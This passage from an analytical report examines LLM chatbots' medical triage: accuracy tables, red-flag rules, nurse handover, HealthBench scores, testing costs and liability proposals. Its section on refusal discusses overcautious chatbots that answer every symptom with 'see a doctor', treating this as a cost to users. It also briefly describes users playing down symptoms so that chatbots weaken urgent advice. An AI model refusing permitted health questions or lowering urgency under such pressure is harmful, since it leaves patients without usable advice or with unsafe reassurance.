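The test cases favoured ALLMTS, though. The company that owns the guidelines also produced the cases, using a language model to draft them and nurses to revise them, and based each case on a single question in a single guideline. Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge this circularity. They also tested ALLMTS on two sets of vignettes from other researchers. Its accuracy fell to 0.41 and 0.58, and its under-triage rate rose to 0.34 and 0.29. In more than half of the errors in the first set, ALLMTS found no matching question and gave no recommendation. Clinical experts thought that the vignettes lacked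 detail and that anyone following the guidelines would have had to ask for more.

ALLMTS treats anything the note doesn't mention as absent. That is reasonable for a nurse's note, because the nurse has probably asked about breathlessness and would have written it down. But it is a serious problem for patients typing at home. Someone who types only "my calf is sore" may also be breathless, and the Oxford participants often left out facts that mattered. The team is developing a version that can mark an answer as unknown, then ask the caller or pass the case to a nurse.

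### Separating how serious from how soon

A lump that might be cancer is serious but doesn't call for an ambulance, while a dislocated shoulder is rarely life-threatening but needs treatment today. Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote an instruction that tells a model to keep these two judgements apart. It asks the model to reason like an experienced clinician doing remote triage and then choose one of four levels of care. The team placed it before the patient-style versions of the 60 Mount Sinai vignettes. This is how the models did compared with their earlier runs on the same messages, when they only had to reply with a letter:

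| Model | Letter only | With the triage instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.8% | 88.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.0% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 66.7% |

The scores of 90.0% and 88.3% are the highest in the paper, but each comes from a single run. GPT-5.3 Instant improved by two cases out of 60. The other four models did worse, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got nine more cases wrong. With extended reasoning turned off, Claude Opus rose to 86.7% and Claude Sonnet to 85.0%. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suspect that a long instruction combined with extended reasoning pushes models towards more urgent advice.

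The results don't show whether the instruction reduced missed emergencies, because the team reported accuracy but no under-triage rate. They also don't show that separating seriousness from urgency caused the gains, since the instruction changed several other things. Adding an instruction like this takes almost no work, but a developer would have to test it again on every new model.

### Red-flag rules

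A red-flag rule sends patients with certain symptoms straight to emergency care or to a person, regardless of what the model would have advised. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) describes one for patients who have recently left hospital. Chest pain, severe bleeding, anaphylaxis or suicidal thoughts trigger an immediate transfer to a clinician, and the model that writes the replies never handles the message. This prevents users from changing the outcome by playing down their symptoms, as they did with the WhatsApp chatbots in Mittal's test.

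A rule that can only raise the urgency of a chatbot's advice can't add under-triage, so its only drawback is more over-triage. In a hypothetical example, 40 people report chest pain and 4 of them have an emergency. Without the rule, the chatbot sends 3 of the 4 to emergency care, along with 12 of the other 36. A rule that sends everyone catches the fourth emergency but adds 24 needless visits, so it is worthwhile only if missing an emergency is more than 24 times as bad as a needless visit.

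*Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* is too optimistic in presenting its rule as working however the patient phrases the message, because software still has to recognise chest pain in "an elephant is sitting on me". A list of classic danger signs also does little to catch a developing emergency in which those signs haven't appeared yet, such as the asthma attack that ChatGPT Health missed.

Patients already use Hartford's PatientGPT, which has both flowcharts and a rule for urgent cases. It still under-triaged some high-risk scenarios when testers tried to make it fail. Rules can also increase under-triage, as they did in the tool that Heerschap and colleagues tested.

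### Asking before advising

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes an instruction that requires a model to begin by asking the few questions whose answers would most change the urgency, such as when the symptom started, how it has changed, and whether the danger signs for that kind of symptom are present. The model can't suggest causes or home remedies until it has asked those questions. If the person mentions a risky plan, such as drinking alcohol or going to sleep, the model must say whether it is safe.

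*PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test for health chatbots, gives a poor mark to advice given without asking relevant questions. It makes an exception for symptoms that clearly require an ambulance, since questions would only cause delay.

Hua and colleagues found that instructions get models to ask questions more often. There is less evidence that the answers lead to better advice. In the hospital triage test by Zhu and colleagues, the model that obtained the most facts had the highest under-triage rate. The models that Srirag and colleagues tested judged urgency no better after a full conversation than after its opening.

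Questions seem to work better when a fixed method determines what to do with the answers. The symptom checker Ada asks structured questions, and in the German trial its advice improved people's choices overall, while ChatGPT's didn't. Janiszewski and colleagues cite a vignette study in which another commercial triage engine was about as accurate as rule-based telephone protocols and equally safe. Engines of this type are already used alongside nurses. A chatbot that asks its own questions and then applies a nursing guideline to the answers might combine the strengths of both, but it would need testing with real patients.

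The main drawback of asking more questions is that people give up. If 5% of users left at each question, about 26% would leave within six questions, without getting any advice. As a compromise, Hua and colleagues suggest that the chatbot ask a few targeted questions and add a brief safety precaution. For example, it would immediately tell a dizzy user to sit down, then give emergency advice if they reported weakness on one side of the body.

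### Saying what would change the advice

A chatbot can also tell the patient what would make the situation more urgent. One reply in the Macquarie study advised going to the emergency department if the patient's glucose was above 250 or ketones were moderate. Of the 48 free-text replies to the four emergency vignettes, 34 included a condition like this. The physician who audited 23 of the team's free-text replies rated 20 as safe, even though the sample included many difficult cases.

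This approach can reduce the harm from under-triage without sending everyone to hospital, but it relies on the patient to judge whether the condition applies. That is much harder with a vague symptom than with a glucose meter reading. In a case from *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), a patient with ischaemic heart disease (a poor blood supply to the heart muscle) wrote that they sometimes got chest tightness and asked whether it was anxiety. The model replied that the symptoms were "very consistent with anxiety" and listed "new or severe chest pain" among the signs that need urgent care, which left the patient to decide whether tightness counted.

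Clinicians judged that reply to be a triage mistake, and the paper suggests the model should have given urgent instructions, such as calling 911. An ambulance might be too much for tightness that comes and goes, but the reply was still wrong to lead with anxiety, because a patient with known heart disease needs a prompt medical assessment of chest tightness. Conditional advice is safest when its main recommendation is acceptable even if the patient ignores the conditions.

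### Handing over to a nurse

Zhou and Li propose that models sort patients' messages and that a clinician check every message that is unclear, labeled urgent by any model, or labeled differently by different models. If two models both labeled a message as needing only self-care, a future service might accept that label without review, as long as it audited a sample of those messages.

A system that sends only some messages to a clinician can't catch an emergency that the model confidently labels as routine. In Zhou and Li's test, a clinician who reviewed everything GPT-4o-mini put in the two most urgent levels would have seen all but one of the urgent messages. With Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the best overall score, the clinician would have missed eight. An overcautious model may therefore be better when a nurse checks its output, because the nurse can send some patients home.

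Passing questions from a chatbot to nurses takes staff time. If people asked a chatbot a million triage questions a week and it passed a fifth of them to nurses for ten minutes each, the service would need about 33,000 nursing hours a week, or roughly 950 full-time nurses. Many would have to work outside office hours. Hua and colleagues cite a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft Copilot in which questions about personal symptoms became more common in the evening.

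There isn't yet much evidence from real patients. The physicians who watched Google's chatbot take histories occasionally corrected or supplemented it, which suggests that live supervision would sometimes help, though those patients already had appointments.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* includes a cheaper hand-off for chatbots that have no nurse to pass patients to. Whenever the model recommends care, it must write a short summary for the patient to read aloud to a clinician or triage line. The summary covers the patient's age, the problem and when it began, which important symptoms are present or absent, and what still needs checking. This could help whoever hears it notice that the chatbot misjudged the urgency, but it doesn't help a patient whom the chatbot told to stay home.

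### Do disclaimers help?

Disclaimers are more common in companies' announcements than in chatbots' replies. OpenAI's January announcement of ChatGPT Health included one (Healthcare Brew, 2026). At the July launch, OpenAI said that ChatGPT can make mistakes and doesn't replace qualified professionals. Winters had sued the company the day before (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

In 2025, a team led by Sonali Sharma at Stanford counted how often models' answers to medical questions said that the AI wasn't qualified to give medical advice. The share fell from about 26% for 2022 models to under 1% for 2025 models. Just telling the user to see a doctor didn't count. Newer models probably haven't reversed the trend, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) lists fewer "excessive or unnecessarily judgmental caveats" as an improvement.

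The loss probably matters less for triage than it may seem. A disclaimer that appears on every reply gives the user no information about their own case:

P(emergency | disclaimer) = P(emergency)

People also learn to ignore constant warnings. Hua and colleagues cite research showing that staff become desensitised to hospital alarms and often override alerts from prescribing software. In the German interviews, patients dismissed answers that sounded generic. If patients did follow a standard "see a doctor" message, people with colds would go to the doctor too. A warning about a specific danger, such as a clot after surgery, is more useful, but the model can give it only if it has detected the danger.

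No trial seems to have tested whether a standard disclaimer changes where people go for care. Repeating the Oxford trial with and without the disclaimer would be an easy way to test this.

### What OpenAI says it has changed

After the Mount Sinai study, Gizmodo reported that an OpenAI spokesperson had described ChatGPT as a work in progress and said more safety updates were coming. In June, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant, then the model for free users, was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care and at asking for missing information. In August it replaced that model with two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Sol, and gave paying users Sol.

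OpenAI measures progress mainly with HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations for which physicians have written scoring rules. Longer answers tend to collect more points, so the company adjusts for length. With L for the average reply length in characters, the adjustment on the main test is

adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (L − 2,000) / 500

These are the adjusted scores, out of 100, from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026):

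| Test | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 49.6 | 49.6 | 51.4 | 53.3 | 55.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 21.6 | 20.2 | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.2 | 94.6 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 37.6 | 32.9 | 38.4 | 44.1 | 54.0 |

OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant, which had scored lower than GPT-5.1 Instant on three of the four tests. GPT-5.5 Instant's gains over GPT-5.1 Instant are under two points, and its Consensus score is slightly lower. GPT-5.6 improved much more, but mostly on HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians rather than patients.

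In the June announcement, OpenAI also reported that physicians had compared 3,500 answers from the new model, older models, and doctors who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. The physicians found that the new model missed fewer red flags and referrals, but OpenAI didn't publish the rates or say how often the model sent people to a doctor needlessly. It also said that automated monitoring had flagged possible factual errors in 71% fewer health replies than two months earlier. Fewer factual errors don't necessarily mean better triage, since ChatGPT Health correctly explained what the asthma patient's raised carbon dioxide meant but still advised waiting.

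A more relevant chart, which OpenAI released with GPT-5 in 2025, gives error rates for urgent situations on HealthBench Consensus: 20.6% for GPT-4o, 1.4% for the small "thinking" version of GPT-5 and 0.4% for the full one. The health sections of the May and August 2026 documents don't report urgent situations separately.

Even that figure would need outside checks. The Mount Sinai team recorded the model behind ChatGPT Health as GPT-5 mini in a thinking mode, apparently the same kind of model that had the 1.4% error rate. It under-triaged in 33 of 64 responses to two emergencies. The versions may have differed, and HealthBench scores free-text replies, while the Mount Sinai test required a letter as the answer. Still, the low error rate on OpenAI's own test did not reveal the problem with asthma. On September 22, OpenAI also corrected the HealthBench scores it had published for GPT-6 Astra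 because it had set up the evaluation incorrectly.

### Refusing to answer, or ending the conversation

Winters wants a court to make ChatGPT refuse requests for diagnosis and end conversations when someone needs immediate care. Refusals prevent bad advice from ChatGPT, but they leave users with whatever they would have relied on otherwise. They therefore reduce missed emergencies only if ChatGPT misses more of them than that alternative does.

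Refusal also affects over-triage, because a chatbot that answers every symptom question with "please see a doctor" gives the same advice for a cold as for a stroke. People who can easily get an appointment lose some time and money. Those who turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a visit have to guess or ask a chatbot with fewer safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests.

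Automatic termination is easier to defend in an emergency, because the chatbot can tell the user to call an ambulance before it stops. But people often need to hear the advice more than once. The Japanese man with the blocked artery asked his chatbot three times before he told his family to call an ambulance. If the chatbot had stopped after its first reply, he would have had to decide based on that reply alone.

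A developer could instead keep the conversation open but stop the model from lowering the urgency of its advice once it has recommended emergency care, unless the user corrects a fact. This would have prevented the WhatsApp chatbots from weakening that advice when users merely played down their symptoms. It would also preserve some false alarms, and users would soon learn to avoid the restriction by starting a new chat.

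## What outside testing, incident reporting and compensation have been proposed?

Outside researchers found ChatGPT Health's problem with asthma only after the launch. Ashwin Ramaswamy, who led the Mount Sinai study, told Fox News that "no independent body evaluates these products before they reach the public", and said we wouldn't accept that for a medication or a medical device. He is right about consumer chatbots, but his comparison slightly overstates how strict device law is, since the FDA lets some symptom checkers reach patients without any review.

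According to *Emerging shadow health systems*, connected products are judged under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation against relevant standards, certification schemes or good practice, but nobody has yet developed these for health chatbots.

### What a pre-release test could include

The FDA's August discussion paper contains the most detailed plan, though it only invites comments and only covers medical devices. The plan is modeled on how doctors qualify, with an exam followed by supervised practice. According to Innolitics, the exam would test the finished product as patients would use it, not the underlying model alone. One part would measure how long the product takes to recommend urgent care as a case develops, whether it reassures people too readily, and how often it under-triages and over-triages. Another part would repeat and reword the same case. This kind of test could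 have exposed the asthma problem, which appeared in most but not all variants of the case.

The second stage, "clinical confirmation", has five possible forms:

- running the product on real patients' past messages
- running it alongside normal care without showing anyone its advice
- having trained actors consult it
- having clinicians judge its handling of real cases
- a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial

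Actors could supply the scripted, multi-turn conversations that Fraile Navarro and colleagues want. But an actor who has learned a case may describe it better than a patient would, so actors can't substitute for the real users in the tests the Oxford team called for.

The FDA also suggests that any grader of the answers, including a language model, should be independent of both the product's maker and the developer of the model being tested. Hua and colleagues' benchmark would not meet this suggested standard, because GPT-5.5 graded its own replies along with all the others.

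There is no agreed pass mark. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the FDA's suggestion of comparing a product with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". For triage, the obvious comparison is with a telephone nurse. The comparison would have to report under-triage and over-triage separately, and emergencies separately from other cases. Otherwise, good results on minor illnesses such as colds could let a product pass despite poor results on emergencies. Hall Render notes that the FDA counts anxiety, wasted resources and a gradual loss of trust among the harms of over-triage.

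### What would testing cost?

None of these proposals seems to include a cost estimate, but a rough one is possible. Suppose a tester writes 200 scripted cases and runs each one 10 times. If two clinicians each spend three minutes reviewing every conversation, the review takes 200 hours of their time in total and costs $30,000 at $150 an hour. Half of the cases would have to be emergencies for the result to mean much. Even with no misses, it takes 59 different emergencies to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. The original Mount Sinai test had two emergencies with a single right answer.

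A trial with real users needs more people. If p₁ is the share of emergencies that people miss without the chatbot and p₂ the share they miss with it, the number of answers needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of 32% and 25%, each group needs about 650 answers on emergencies. Adding the same number on non-emergencies, to measure over-triage, brings the total for both groups to about 2,600 answers. At $20 each, that is $52,000 before staff costs.

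A large developer could easily afford either test once, but models change every few months. Harvey Castro, an emergency physician in Texas, told Fox News that these products need "continuous auditing, not one-time studies". Scripted tests are cheap enough to repeat at every update, but a trial with people might have to wait for major updates. Innolitics has proposed that companies whose products use someone else's model rerun a test set every night to detect unannounced changes.

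The FDA has asked whether stronger monitoring after release could justify accepting more uncertainty before it, an approach Innolitics favours. This approach suits triage less well than most products. A radiologist may reread a scan that software misread, but there is no comparable record to review when a patient stays home on a chatbot's advice.

### Who would report a missed emergency?

Patients may never learn that the advice was wrong, and those who die can't report it. A relative would have to find the conversation, or an emergency doctor would have to ask about it. The intake question that Etkin and Joralemon recommend would help identify these cases, whatever its effect on malpractice law.

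It still isn't clear where the doctor should send the report. In the American system, as described in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again. These rules don't clearly apply to a general chatbot that its developer doesn't treat as a device. Members of the public have had a voluntary form since 2007, but *Waldo*, a study of finding side effects in people's own accounts, describes it as little known and cumbersome. The study also cites evidence that up to 98% of device reports come from manufacturers.

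The reports that are filed are often poor. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices. The location of the event was missing from every report and the date from 32%. Two reports were classed as deaths, and both stated that the device had nothing to do with the death. About 91% were classed as "malfunctions", a category that suits a broken glucose meter better than a chatbot, because a chatbot that tells someone with a clot to wait two days shows its user no sign of a fault.

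Even good incident reports can't show how often patients are harmed, and neither can the published cases. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 16% of 266 reports on machine-learning devices described actual harm, but that isn't the percentage of patients who were harmed.

ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, has expanded its free and confidential reporting network to cover AI errors, including near misses. It investigates each report and tells the sender its findings. In its survey of 124 people, mostly safety, quality and risk managers, 31% believed they had seen a wrong or misleading AI output in the past year and another 35% weren't sure, which suggests that few patients would recognize such errors. The network asks health care providers for reports, so it would learn of a missed emergency at home only if the patient later saw a clinician who linked it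 to the chatbot's advice.

### What chat logs could add

A chat log records what the patient typed, what the chatbot replied and when, which would supply some of the information missing from ordinary incident reports. It usually doesn't show whether a patient who stopped typing recovered, went to hospital or died.

One of the FDA's ideas for monitoring is to have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations. If 5% of triage questions concern an emergency and the chatbot under-triages a quarter of those, a random sample of 1,000 triage conversations would contain about 12 misses. Reviewing the sample at five minutes per conversation would take about 83 hours. Searching for words like "chest pain" would be quicker but, like a red-flag rule, could miss emergencies described in unusual wording.

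Privacy is the main obstacle to sharing chatbot conversations with regulators. Flashman recalls Care.data, an English plan to join up patients' records. Up to 1.5 million people had registered to opt out by May 2016, and the health service closed the programme that July. He finds it strange that the public now shares so much with commercial chatbots, which aren't covered by the safeguards that applied to Care.data. A developer that passed conversations to a regulator without asking users could provoke a similar reaction. Removing names may not be enough to hide a user's identity if a chat mentions a rare illness and a small town.

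Asking patients for permission to use their conversations is safer, but it leaves out many of the worst cases because people who died can't give it. A button that let a patient or relative send a conversation to an independent body would at least make it easy to report individual cases. To measure error rates, outside clinicians could review a random sample of conversations on the developer's own systems and publish only the totals.

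### Testing on past triage failures

Sweden requires care providers to report events that caused or could have caused serious injury, and it makes the reports public. In *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, Ilicki, Edman and colleagues (2025) used reports of telephone triage errors to test a rule-based symptom checker that most Swedish regions offer alongside their nurse line.

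The team turned 69 of 146 reports from 2010 to March 2021 into vignettes. They dropped the other 77, mainly because the reports lacked detail but sometimes because the cases were extremely atypical. Seven physicians who didn't know the study's purpose each played the patient in every vignette, for a total of 483 trials. The team excluded 93 of these, 35 because five vignettes proved too vague and 58 because the physician had added or left out symptoms.

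In the remaining 390 trials, the checker chose the right urgency level 91% of the time. It chose that level or a higher one, which Ilicki and colleagues count as safe, 94% of the time.

| Right level of care | Trials | Correct | Too relaxed | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 294 | 283 | 11 | n/a |
| Within a few hours | 64 | 48 | 14 | 2 |
| Within 24 hours | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Next free slot in office hours | 18 | 11 | 0 | 7 |

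These results look better than they are. Three-quarters of the trials called for immediate care, so a checker that told everyone to seek immediate care would have scored 75% for accuracy and 100% for safety. All 25 under-triage errors came from four of the 64 vignettes. If we count vignettes instead of trials, the checker failed on about 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2.5% to 15%.

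Two of those four vignettes concerned children who were drinking or urinating a lot, which can be the first sign of type 1 diabetes. The Swedish guidelines call for an assessment within a few hours. The checker's designers had deliberately relaxed this to 24 hours for children without other signs, such as vomiting or breath that smells of acetone. Under that rule, a child whose condition is developing into an emergency would be directed to faster assessment only after the classic signs appeared.

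The study also has a conflict of interest, since its authors' affiliations include Platform24, which sells digital triage software, and three authors set the reference answers. They based those answers on the same national guidelines as the checker's rules, so the study mainly tests whether software applies those guidelines consistently. That is still useful to test. Ilicki and colleagues cite a study of malpractice claims in which the nurses' main errors were not following the guidelines and not listening to the caller, and software with fixed rules does not skip questions. But physicians entered the symptoms, and even they strayed from the vignette in about one in eight usable trials, so patients would probably do worse.

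Past failures are nonetheless a good source of test cases, because they show where triage has actually gone wrong. Testing a chatbot this way would take some changes:

1. Include only what the patient had said when the advice was given, not the eventual diagnosis.
2. Put it in a patient's words, and hold back some facts until the chatbot asks.
3. Have clinicians with no link to the developer decide the right level of care.
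4. Mix in cases that staff triaged correctly, many of them minor, so that sending everyone to hospital scores badly.
5. Keep the cases secret, since a model may have seen published ones in training.

Ilicki and colleagues also want the mixture in the fourth step. The bigger difficulty is getting cases. They had cases because the law required health care providers to report their mistakes, but chatbot developers have no such general duty.

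### Hazard notices and international guidance

ECRI, which ranks the year's most significant technology hazards for hospitals, put misuse of AI chatbots first for 2026. Its reasons, given in *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, include confident wrong answers and the prospect that rising costs and clinic closures will push more patients towards chatbots. AI-enabled health technologies in general ranked first in 2025, according to ECRI's *Artificial Intelligence Healthcare Resource Hub*.

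ECRI's ranking is based on expert judgement, not a count of injuries, and it isn't mainly about triage. Its main example is a chatbot that approved a dangerous position for an electrode used in surgery. The Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026* adds that ECRI tested only general chatbots, not health products such as ChatGPT Health. ECRI advises users to check chatbot answers with a knowledgeable source, which is sensible for a question about vitamins but little help to someone who is breathless at night. Its advice to health systems is more practical and includes regularly auditing their AI tools.

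The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) advises governments to require independent audits, after release, of large models that companies deploy on a large scale. According to Gavi, the guidance also calls for ways to compensate patients who are harmed. In a WHO survey of its European region, published in November 2025, only 4 of 50 countries had liability standards for AI in health.

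WHO also has rules on AI that appear to cover its own work. WHO (2026) permits a virtual assistant to give health information to the public but forbids using AI for medical advice that no health professional has verified. Without that verification, telling a particular person to stay home would seem to be forbidden. The rules don't bind chatbot companies.

### Who should bear the cost of an injury?

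Each of the main proposals closes some parts of the accountability gap and neglects others.

| Proposal | Prevents errors? | Detects them? | Compensates patients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict developer liability | Indirectly, through the cost of claims | Only when someone sues | Yes, if they prove causation |
| Compulsory insurance | Indirectly, through premiums | Perhaps, if insurers demand data | Only alongside liability |
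| No-fault fund | Little, unless fees reflect risk | Yes, through claims | Yes, without proof of fault |
| Licensing | Yes | Yes, if monitoring works | Only if the licence assigns liability |
| Safe harbour | Yes, if audits are good | Only what auditors look for | No, it makes claims harder |

*AI product liability under EU and Canadian laws* argues for strict liability because consumers can't see the risks of an AI product and may not read or understand its disclaimers. The new EU directive already adopts much of this approach. The main objection is that patients would still have to prove causation, the hardest part of Winters's case.

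Compulsory insurance would ensure that a small developer could pay a large award. The European Parliament asked for it in 2020 for high-risk AI, but the European Commission left it out of the liability law it proposed in 2022 and has since withdrawn. Such insurance is hard to price. In the earlier example, 5,000 of a million people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms follow advice that isn't urgent enough. If 1% of them win $500,000 each, the expected cost is $25 per question. If only 0.01% do, it is 25 cents. Nobody has the data to choose between these figures. *Artificial intelligence in primary care* uses the example of an AI tool that misjudges chest pain to illustrate why insurers are hesitant.

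A no-fault fund would do the most for the woman with the clot in her lung, because she could claim compensation without suing anyone. Sweden has a similar scheme for avoidable injuries in health care, and the United States has one for vaccine injuries, paid for by a tax on each dose. Chatbot developers could pay into the fund through a fee based on use. One cent a week for each of the 300 million people who bring health questions to ChatGPT would raise about $156 million a year, enough for about 310 awards of $500,000.

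The fund would still have to decide whether the chatbot caused the harm. With that many users, a lot of people who fall seriously ill will have asked a chatbot first, whether or not its advice made any difference. A flat fee would also charge careful and careless developers the same. Fees could instead rise with a product's measured under-triage rate, but that requires independent tests that don't yet exist.

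Licensing would treat the software more like a clinician. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) support it in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, arguing that current device rules suit narrow, well-defined tasks. According to Medical Dialogues, their plan makes the supervising clinician and the institution liable for high-risk functions, and the developer liable, even for malpractice, when a model handles lower-risk functions with some autonomy. Triage would be hard to classify under this plan, because no one knows whether a question about a sore calf is high-risk until it has been answered.

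Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a more detailed licensing proposal in April 2026. Bergman explains in an interview on Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent* page that an AI would have to match the median human score on all three US medical licensing exams, then work under supervision in a clinic. Its licence would cover a defined range of tasks and last a year or two. A new federal office, funded by developers' fees, would run the system, and hospitals would have to check each product on their own patients.

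The supervised stage is the strongest part of the plan. The exams are the weakest, because exam scores in the Oxford trial were a poor guide to how well people did with a chatbot's help. The plan is also aimed at AI that practises medicine in a clinic, so a company that says its chatbot isn't a doctor could probably avoid it, much as it can avoid device law now.

Safe harbours give developers legal protection if they meet a standard. The RISE Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would protect developers that publish certain information about their models, but only when a professional such as a doctor uses the product. It wouldn't apply to a patient using a chatbot alone. California's SB 813, as introduced the same year, was broader and would have given developers a defence in injury suits if a private body had certified their models.

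Shielding companies from patients' claims if they pass an outside audit would give them a reason to submit to one, which no other proposal does without compulsion. But patients would lose their claims in the cases that the auditors failed to foresee. An auditor who relied on OpenAI's own test of urgent situations, for instance, would probably have missed the problem with asthma. A milder version would let a developer use a passed audit as evidence of reasonable care, which the patient could rebut. The developer would lose that protection whenever it changed the model without retesting it.
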